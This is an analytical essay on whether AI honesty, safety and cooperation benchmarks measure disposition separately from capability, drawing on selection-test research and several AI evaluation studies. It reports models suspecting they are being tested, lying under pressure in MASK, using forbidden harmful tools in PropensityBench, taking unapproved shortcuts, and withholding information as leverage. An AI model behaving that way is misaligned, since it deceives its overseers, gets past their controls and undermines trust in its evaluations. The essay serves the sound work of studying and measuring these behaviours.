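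*Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance in operational selection* compares 946 medical residents, who took a test for their own development, with 275 applicants to residency programmes. The applicants scored higher after the researchers controlled for the instructions, but the two groups were different people, so faking may not explain the whole gap. Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel, in *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, avoided this problem by testing the same 203 people twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to look good. Faking raised "would" scores by 0.34 standard deviations among people who answered honestly first, and by 0.15 among those who faked first.

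### Recognising what the tester wants

In Buehl, Melchers and colleagues' *Tell me sweet little lies* (2018), people did better in an interview when they answered as job applicants than when they answered honestly. Those with higher cognitive ability improved more, as did those who were better at identifying what the interviewers were rating. The interview scores therefore depended more on ability when people were trying to impress.

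Interview scores predicted academic performance better when people answered as applicants. When people answered honestly, the scores better predicted contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues. Buehl and colleagues conclude that faking does not simply harm validity. Honest answers look more useful for incremental validity, because ability already predicts academic performance well but predicts helpfulness much less well.

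Psychologists disagree about whether this ability is a nuisance. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* treats it as part of a broader skill at reading situations, which may help explain why selection methods predict job performance. Someone who can tell what an interviewer wants may also be good at telling what a customer wants. An employer who removed this skill from the scores could predict performance less accurately, although it would be wrong to credit the lost accuracy to honesty or diligence.

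Letting ability affect the score is harder to justify in AI safety tests. A developer wants to know what a model will do when nobody is testing it, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a misleading score. If more capable models are better at detecting tests, safety scores could rise with capability without any change in disposition.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that leading models can reason about being evaluated and may behave differently when they do. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by making their tests resemble ordinary work. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, seven tasks in a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The agent has to find both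 by reading files, logs and policies, because the prompt doesn't mention the shortcut.

Only 11 of 1,680 runs, or 0.65%, contained clear signs that a model suspected a test. This count includes only suspicions that a model put into readable text, and the number left unexpressed is unknown. The models avoided the shortcut in ten of the 11 runs, but they also avoided it in about 95% of all runs, so these cases can't show whether suspicion improved behaviour.

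### Separating belief from statement

A model can fail a truthfulness test because it doesn't know the truth. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge out of the score by comparing what a model says with what it appears to believe.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about it three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. They also give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement. A second language model works out which position each reply takes, and a program then makes two comparisons:

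- accuracy compares the belief with the truth
- honesty compares the statement made under pressure with the belief

A model that believes the poverty rate was 3%, and gives that figure under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. So the honesty score measures something other than knowledge, but it still varies with scale. Compute accounts for about 36% of the variation in the honesty ranking, and models trained with more compute tend to lie more.

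Some of this relation may exist because weak models often have no consistent belief to contradict. The table shows three models from the full results. A definite answer here is one the researchers could classify as honest or as a lie.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
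| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score because it lies least often overall. But when it gives a definite answer, it lies about half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet does.

This doesn't explain the whole relation. Across the 32 models in the full results, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of lies is 0.55, and it falls only to 0.49 when just the definite answers are counted. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the relation between honesty and compute also weakened but remained negative. It disappeared when they also applied a stricter rule that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. Whether honesty falls as models grow therefore depends partly on the scoring.

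Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. This is better evidence that the score reflects disposition. The instruction didn't teach the models any facts about the topics, so a gain in knowledge can't explain the improvement.

The design defines honesty narrowly, covering false statements about checkable facts but not misleading omissions or opinions. The researchers build the intent to deceive into the prompts and don't check for it separately. Some prompts directly ask for disinformation, so the score also depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests. The automated scoring also makes mistakes; it agreed with the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

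These researchers also wanted realistic scenarios, so they avoided AI-written prompts with names like "ABC Company", which could make a scenario look like a test. They excluded obviously fictional situations because a false statement there might be only role-play.

### Two ways to finish the same task

If behaving safely takes more skill than behaving harmfully, a weak model may behave harmfully because it can't behave safely. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives agents two software tools that can supposedly complete the same task. One is safe, and the other involves a dangerous action, such as bypassing security controls. The instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would do.

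The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, lost revenue or its own replacement. It can take up to 12 turns after each message. A model's propensity score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point.

Twelve models' scores averaged 46.9% and ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the pressure messages, the average was 18.6%. When asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so knowledge of the rules can't explain the differences in their scores. Nearly all of them would have received full marks on a test of what models should do.

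Sehwag and colleagues compared safety, defined as 100 minus the propensity score, with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they conclude that propensity is largely separate from capability. But with 12 models, the 95% interval is about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are also compatible with a fairly strong relation. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability, since users may vote for style.

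The safe tool is also harder to use than the harmful one, though both are supposed to achieve the same result. An agent has to gather information with other tools before it can use the safe one, while the harmful one needs no input. A model that is bad at gathering information may therefore choose the harmful tool because it is easier. Without pressure messages, Llama 3.1 8B used the harmful tool in 37.6% of scenarios and the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 11.9%, as one would expect if ability mattered. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 37.1% and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 3.7%, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

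When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged, the average score rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. They take this as a sign that safety training is shallow. It could also mean that some models fail to connect a harmless name with the warning, which would be partly a failure of understanding.

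This control makes the situation artificial. The tools only simulate dangerous actions, and the safe tool never works. The score therefore mostly measures how long a model follows the rules when doing so can't finish the task. The model may behave differently when a safe method is available.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the official procedure work in seven of their eight versions of each task, and scored completion separately from use of the shortcut. In those seven versions, the models completed the task in 98.9% of valid runs, so an inability to do it properly is unlikely to explain the shortcuts in these runs.

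But realistic tasks with a working safe option produce few violations. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Each model had 168 runs, so a model with a true rate of 3% could easily take the shortcut from one to nine times. That makes it very hard to rank the other eight models or to correlate their scores with anything else.

Blocking the official procedure produced more violations, with shortcuts rising from 4 of 210 runs to 37. It also brought ability back into the score, because taking a shortcut now required the ability to get around the controls. An agent that took no shortcut might have been unwilling, or might have tried and failed.

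### Leaving accuracy out of the score

Sometimes designers can keep the same questions and change only the formula. The Brier score of a model's confidence, for example, mixes calibration with accuracy. To separate them for a model whose confidence varies, group its answers by stated confidence and call its overall accuracy A:

Brier score = calibration term + A × (1 − A) − resolution

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and A, so it is high when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both averages weight each group by its number of answers.

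Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 95% to half of its answers and 45% to the rest, and its accuracy in each half matches the confidence it assigned.

| | Always claims 70% | Claims 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 |
| A × (1 − A) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |

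Calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it leaves out the other two terms of the Brier score. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that Brier scores on MMLU correlated at 0.955 with the general capability score, while calibration error correlated at only 0.201.

This loses resolution. Both models in the example have perfect calibration, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. A developer could also train a model to state its average accuracy every time, which would give it excellent calibration but would not help users judge any particular answer. The Brier score is harder to game, because a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

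A score that leaves out accuracy can still be correlated with it. If every model claimed 90% confidence, a model that was right 60% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.30, and one that was right 80% of the time would have an error of 0.10. Among models less than 90% accurate, calibration error would rank them in the same order as accuracy, which usually rises with capability. The low correlation in the 2024 study therefore depends on how overconfident those models were, and newer models could give a different result.

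## Whether cooperation scores are capability scores

In many games, a selfish player who thinks ahead does best by cooperating. A high score on a cooperation test can therefore come from goodwill or from skill at working out which choices benefit the player most. Economists have tried to tell the two apart in people by measuring their intelligence and personality before having them play.

### Intelligence and personality in repeated games

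*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) compared groups that differed in intelligence, conscientiousness or agreeableness but were otherwise very similar. The details here come from the working paper behind it (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016). The 792 participants, mostly British university students, took a test of abstract reasoning and a personality questionnaire. Two days later they came back to play games for money. In most sessions, everyone had a similar score on one trait, but the researchers didn't tell them this.

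The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 50 and the other earns 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a match ended, each player got a new partner.

Cooperating in this game takes foresight more than kindness. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 2 points immediately, but if the partner then defects for the rest of the match, the defector loses 23 points in every later round. A match lasts three more rounds on average.

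The researchers sorted 130 of the participants into groups by reasoning score. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Many people in the lower-scoring groups chose badly even by selfish standards. In the last five matches, about 44% of the people in those groups defected throughout and earned 29 points a round, when cooperating with partners who cooperated would have earned them 36.

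Able people didn't cooperate in every game. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one higher-scoring session. The payoffs help to explain this, because they imply that starting with cooperation is worthwhile at 50% only if nearly four in ten partners will respond in kind, compared with about one in six when the chance of another round is 75%. In the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner gains nothing, both kinds of group soon cooperated and kept doing so.

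In the first round, groups high in agreeableness cooperated about 10 percentage points more than groups low in agreeableness, but the difference was small by the end. In a regression of all participants' first choices in the prisoner's dilemma, agreeableness predicted cooperation with intelligence held constant, while the effect of intelligence was not statistically significant.

Over the whole session, the order reversed. Across 526 people, moving from the bottom to the top of the reasoning scale was associated with 31 percentage points more cooperation. The same move was associated with 10 points more cooperation for agreeableness and 6 points less for conscientiousness, but neither association was statistically significant. These regressions estimate the effect of each trait with the others held constant. They don't show how much R² increases when personality is added to intelligence.

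Conscientiousness had a clearer effect when the researchers grouped people by it. The more conscientious groups cooperated less, even after controlling for intelligence. Proto and colleagues attribute this to caution, since a player who cooperates risks earning only 12 points. An employer who took cooperation in this game as a sign of conscientiousness would therefore favor less conscientious people.

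What a game measures depends on which rounds the designer counts, because first choices depend more on disposition and choices late in the session depend more on ability. Cooperation also depends on players' beliefs about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in less intelligent partners.

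### Why the sign depends on the game

For AI models too, the link between cooperation and capability depends on the game. In games about a shared resource, such as a fish stock, agents must work out how much they can take without destroying it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation of this kind, GovSim, in which smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. Cooperation scores from GovSim should therefore rise with capability.

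Their own experiment used a public goods game, where a good reasoner can find a reason not to cooperate. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common pool. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. If all seven use the same pool, each gets 32 tokens back when everyone contributes everything. But an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do.

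Agents also chose between two pools each round. In one pool, members could spend tokens from a separate allowance to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the other agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The prompts gave the agents the rules but no goal.

The four models without special training in reasoning contributed on average between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B). The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting). People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3.

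The reasoning models all came from OpenAI and differ from the others in more than how long they reason, so these results don't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. Comparing o3-mini's three reasoning settings is cleaner because the model stays the same. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But its average payoff per round fell from 43.7 tokens at low to 37.0 at high, probably because it punished more. If the score were group earnings instead of contributions, more reasoning would have made o3-mini look less cooperative.

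### Rules that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the rules of the games while keeping the models the same. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, against each other and copies of themselves. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

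In one-shot games, all the newer models defected, in most cases every time. The two that weren't using reasoning also defected, so the 2025 study's split between reasoning models and others had disappeared. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the newer models were following their instructions correctly when they defected. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o recognised the better action but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This evidence therefore does not show that GPT-4o is the best cooperator.

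They then added arrangements that can make cooperation the selfish choice. One let players agree on payments between them. For example, in their prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other earns 0. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Another arrangement let players hand their decision to a mediator, which could cooperate only if every player had handed over their decision.

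The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Rules | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Average after users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
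| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Selecting models for selfish success reduced cooperation in single rounds but made cooperation nearly universal under the other rules. The same skill therefore lowers a cooperation score in one test and raises it in another. GPT-4o cooperated most in single rounds and earned the least under all four sets of rules in the table.

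But these scores are payoffs, which a model can raise by exploiting others. The ranking also changed when agents met new partners each round and could see those partners' past behaviour. Qwen3-30B earned the most under those rules, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the least. A model that does well with contracts may not do well when it can rely only on other agents' reputations.

### Longer memory and less cooperation

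More information can also make a model less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 9.5% of the time when it could see 80.

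Removing memory entirely also reduced cooperation, with rates near zero in two of the games. Agents need some history to reward good behaviour, but a long record of old defections seems to make many of them unforgiving. When the researchers replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the decline.

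Model size affected cooperation in at least one family of models. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6% as its memory of past rounds grew, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating. A test that let the models remember only two rounds would have missed most of this gap.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change cooperation without changing capability. They trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning about a public goods game. With an 80-round memory, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in the four games, three of which it had not trained on. Its general performance on mathematics, knowledge and programming benchmarks did not get worse.

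This is better evidence than a low correlation across models that cooperation can change independently of general capability, because the researchers changed one and checked the other. It is less clear what they changed. They chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It may also have learned to plan ahead in games, an ability that mathematics and programming benchmarks might not detect.

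### Separating willingness from competence

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes the conflict of interest that makes the other games hard to interpret. Ten copies of the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with some of the 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what.

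Agents can ask for information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 for it, but every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. The best policy is therefore to request everything needed, send everything requested and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average.

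The eight models completed between 5.8% and 78.9% of that number. Their output correlated at 0.16 with their Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users' votes. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But with eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data can't rule out a strong relation in either direction. Output also depends on more than cooperation, because an agent that shares everything but forgets to submit its tasks will produce little.

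To separate the two, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf. The agents decide whether to send what others need, so low output should mean that they are withholding information.
- With automatic fulfilment, the system answers every request truthfully. The agents still have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so low output should mean that they are bad at the work.

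The table shows output as a percentage of the simple program's. The middle column measures cooperation, and the last measures competence.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (cooperation) | Fulfilment automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
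| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced little in the ordinary game, but apparently for opposite reasons. o3 scored 94.9% on competence and only 15.2% on cooperation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but did the work badly. If a benchmark reported only output, both models would score low and a developer couldn't tell what to fix.

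Other evidence supports the diagnosis for o3. The agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. When the researchers paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. The payment changed its incentives without teaching it how to do the tasks.

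The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and in the ordinary game it answered 94.6% of requests. Automating its requests should have helped, or at least done no harm, yet its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. One reason is that its agents then submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95.4%. Perhaps the many automatic requests distracted them. Whatever the cause, an agent that fails to submit its own finished work isn't withholding anything from the others, so the cooperation score partly reflects incompetence.

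Spelling out the best policy in the instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output, even though its competence score was already 95.3%. This was a bigger gain than the 75% from paying it to share. The instructions told agents both how to do the tasks and to send information when asked, so they could have improved either competence or cooperation.

### An increment from the same game

Yadav and colleagues don't calculate how much the cooperation score adds to the competence score, but their results include the three correlations needed for the two-predictor formula. The figures below are new calculations from the table above. The outcome is output when nothing is automated.

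| Correlation across the eight models | |
|---|---|
| Competence and output | 0.55 |
| Cooperation and output | 0.62 |
| Competence and cooperation | −0.17 |

Competence alone explains output with an R² of 0.30, and adding cooperation raises it to 0.83. The gain of 0.53 is larger than the 0.39 that cooperation explains alone because the two scores are negatively correlated. Models such as o3 and GPT-5-mini combine high competence with low cooperation, which hides part of each score's relation to output until both are in the regression. The partial correlation between cooperation and output, controlling for competence, is 0.87.

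The gain doesn't depend on any single model. When models are left out one at a time, it ranges from 0.34 (without o3) to 0.71 (without GPT-4.1-mini). The paper's analysis of the agents' notes lists different outputs for several models, including 27 tasks per run for o3-mini instead of 103, but R² still rises from 0.21 to 0.69 with those outputs.

Still, with only eight models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.98, and it is calculated as if the models were unrelated, although OpenAI made four of them. In a panel this small, adding random numbers as a predictor alongside competence would raise R² by about 0.12 on average.

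The main problem, which a larger panel wouldn't solve, is that both predictors and the outcome come from the same game. An agent's output in the ordinary game depends on how well it requests and submits, and on how readily the other copies share. The two scores measure those same activities with one side automated, so together they should predict output. Any quirk in the prompts or message format would also affect all three results and strengthen the correlations between them.

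The competence score is also a narrow baseline, since it measures skill at this one game. A developer is more likely to have a general rating, such as the one from Chatbot Arena. That rating explains about 2.5% of the variation in output. Cooperation alone explains 39%, and adding the rating can't lower that figure, so cooperation adds at least 0.36 to R² beyond the rating. But the rating predicts almost nothing here, so it is easy to improve on, and the competence score would improve on it too.

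The results are more useful for diagnosis than for choosing a model. They give a developer reason to try a sharing bonus with o3 and better task instructions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose a model for a shared code base, the developer would need to know whether the cooperation score predicts conflicts there among models that are equally good at the work.

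## Direct tests of whether AI disposition scores add to capability

To find an increment, researchers need an outcome separate from both the disposition test and the capability test. Neither Sehwag and colleagues nor Yadav and colleagues had such an outcome, though both found little correlation between their scores and users' ratings of the same models. A few studies from 2026 do have one, and Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test.

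### Three outcomes for agent safety scores

Wang and colleagues ran the official versions of four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo whether it resists prompt injection. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so they left it out of the main analyses. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised MMLU and GPQA scores.

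They then measured three outcomes with separate tests:

- success at 40 simulated customer-service tasks
- avoidance of serious misconduct in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios
- safe responses to 50 harmful requests, each combined with three published jailbreaks

The analysis adjusted for capability using partial correlations based on ranks. If a model's capability predicts that it will rank tenth for safety and the model ranks fifth, it is five places safer than expected. A positive partial correlation means that models safer than expected also tend to do better than expected on the outcome.

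The table gives simple correlations for capability and partial correlations for the safety scores, each based on 19 to 21 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model labels correctly.

| | Task success | Avoiding misconduct | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
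| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only one of the partial correlations, the 0.72, is statistically significant.

The table omits R-Judge's official score, F1, because a program can outscore some models on it by labeling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). In R-Judge p is 0.527, so this program would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models.

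### How large an effect the study could miss

None of the safety scores detectably improved the prediction of task success, but the study could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more. A score with a partial correlation of 0.62 would explain 38% of the variation in task success that capability does not explain.

Few tests used in personnel selection have effects large enough to detect in a small sample of AI models. Integrity tests have a partial correlation of about 0.48 with job performance in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 figures, which later researchers think are too high. A study would need about 33 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. For conscientiousness tests, the 2022 estimates imply a partial correlation of about 0.20, which would take nearly 200 models to detect with the same probability.

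The intervals are also wide. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the interval for AgentHarm and task success ran from −0.79 to 0.23, and the one for InjecAgent from −0.28 to 0.62.

### Two tests of harmful compliance

AgentHarm has a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which looks like a very large increment over capability. Capability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the jailbreak ranking, and AgentHarm for about half.

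But the two tests measure nearly the same thing. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, the jailbreak test gives a chatbot requests for harmful help, and both scores reflect how far the model complies. Both tests also use OpenAI models as graders. Similarly, an employer who found that one honesty questionnaire predicted scores on another still wouldn't know whether either one predicts theft. Wang and colleagues accordingly call their result convergent evidence. They also had seven language models sort neutral descriptions of the tests into categories, and all seven put AgentHarm and the jailbreak test together, under blocking harm.

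Knowing that tests agree is still useful, because safety tests with similar aims often disagree. But developers can't use that agreement to predict how a model will behave outside such tests.

AgentHarm's safety score also depends partly on ability. The score is 1 minus the average share of each harmful task's steps that the agent completed. Refusals don't count separately, so an agent that attempts something harmful and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, among the 18 models with results on all three main benchmarks. It also had the second-lowest GPQA score, so its high safety score may reflect either a tendency to refuse or an inability to complete the tasks.

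Incompetence probably doesn't explain the 0.72, though. When Wang and colleagues replaced the safety score with models' refusal rate on AgentHarm's tasks, the partial correlation was still 0.67. A habit of refusing everything doesn't seem to explain it either, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests.

The size of the correlation is uncertain. When the researchers resampled developers, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and when the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. At 0.46, the interval included zero.

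AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding misconduct was only 0.13. A model that refuses harmful requests might still misbehave when nobody asks it to, but 19 models are too few to be confident that the two correlations differ.

### Capability and misconduct

More capable models completed more of the customer-service tasks but seemed to behave worse in the fictional scenarios. Among the 20 models with both outcomes, capability correlated 0.60 with task success and −0.41 with avoiding misconduct. In Project A, ability predicted soldiers' technical skill much better than their discipline. Among the AI models, the correlation appeared to change direction between task success and conduct, which would be a good reason to test conduct separately.

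However, the negative correlation weakened when Wang and colleagues added more models. It was −0.44 in the original 21 and −0.16 across all 40. Among the 19 new models alone, it was 0.07.

Wang and colleagues added the models in two stages. Before the second, they predicted that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22, so −0.44 remained possible. The original interval had also included zero. The new models may really be different, or the first 21 may have given an unusually strong result by chance. The combined panel can't settle this, partly because it includes the models that first showed the relation. They also didn't test the new models on the customer-service tasks, so nobody knows whether the contrast between the two outcomes would hold for those models.

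R-Judge specificity showed the strongest sign of adding to capability in predicting misconduct, but that sign also weakened. Its partial correlation was 0.41 among the 18 models with all three main benchmarks and 0.23 among 25 models. The researchers had set 0.30 as the minimum for continuing, so they stopped running R-Judge on new models.

The result also depended on the scoring rule used for R-Judge. Among the same 18 models, balanced accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.19 with avoiding misconduct, while recall, the share of unsafe records that a model labels unsafe, had a partial correlation of −0.46. Someone who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could present R-Judge as predicting either good or bad conduct.

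The models differ in ways that this measure of capability does not explain. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same capability score, but they avoided misconduct in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions, respectively. Across seven developers with at least three models each, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in misconduct and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, after adjustment for capability.

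This leaves plenty for a disposition score to predict, but it also suggests a stricter baseline. Buyers already know which company made a model, so by Sechrest's standard a safety score should improve on predictions made from capability and the developer's name together. The partial correlations in the table adjust only for capability.

### Propensities with an ideal band

Correlations like these work best when more of a disposition is consistently better or consistently worse. But Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that with many propensities, too much and too little can both cause failure. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest average payoff, $15, but a model that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless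 chooses the 1% chance.

They give each question an ideal band of propensity, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. For a model with propensity θ, the probability of success is:

P = S(k(θ − L)) × S(k(U − θ)) / S(kw)²

Here S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses for ability. The half-width of the band is w = (U − L) / 2, and k = a + e^(1/w) − 1 sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the edges. S(k(θ − L)) is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and S(k(U − θ)) is small when it has too much. Dividing by S(kw)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Narrower bands have a larger k and so sharper edges, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at L and U.

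In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If a = 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly. The probability of a correct choice falls to 54% for a model at 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. If a question had no upper limit, the formula would become the ordinary one for ability, in which more ability is always better.

A study of incremental validity could entirely miss a disposition of this kind. If models with propensities of −2, 0 and 2 succeeded 20%, 90% and 20% of the time, propensity would have zero correlation with success even though it mattered a great deal. To detect the effect, researchers would have to fit a curve or measure each model's distance from the band.

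To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues created about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering on matters one doesn't know about. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question. The researchers then instructed 12 models to lean toward or away from each propensity at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and calculated the θ that best fitted the answers. θ correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and propensity. The method can therefore detect a change in disposition, at least when the instruction is explicit and the questions are easy.

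### Predicting success question by question

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether propensities improve predictions based on capabilities. They rated each question on 18 capability demands and trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They then added ratings of the question's propensity demands and measured the change in AUROC, or how well the predictions separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

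The first test used 360 questions about short texts. Half couldn't be answered from the text, and models had to say so. Adding a rating of how much each question demands caution about unknown matters raised the average AUROC by a little under 0.02, from a starting point of 0.67 to 0.69. This may be an easy case, because the rating could largely show which questions have no answer.

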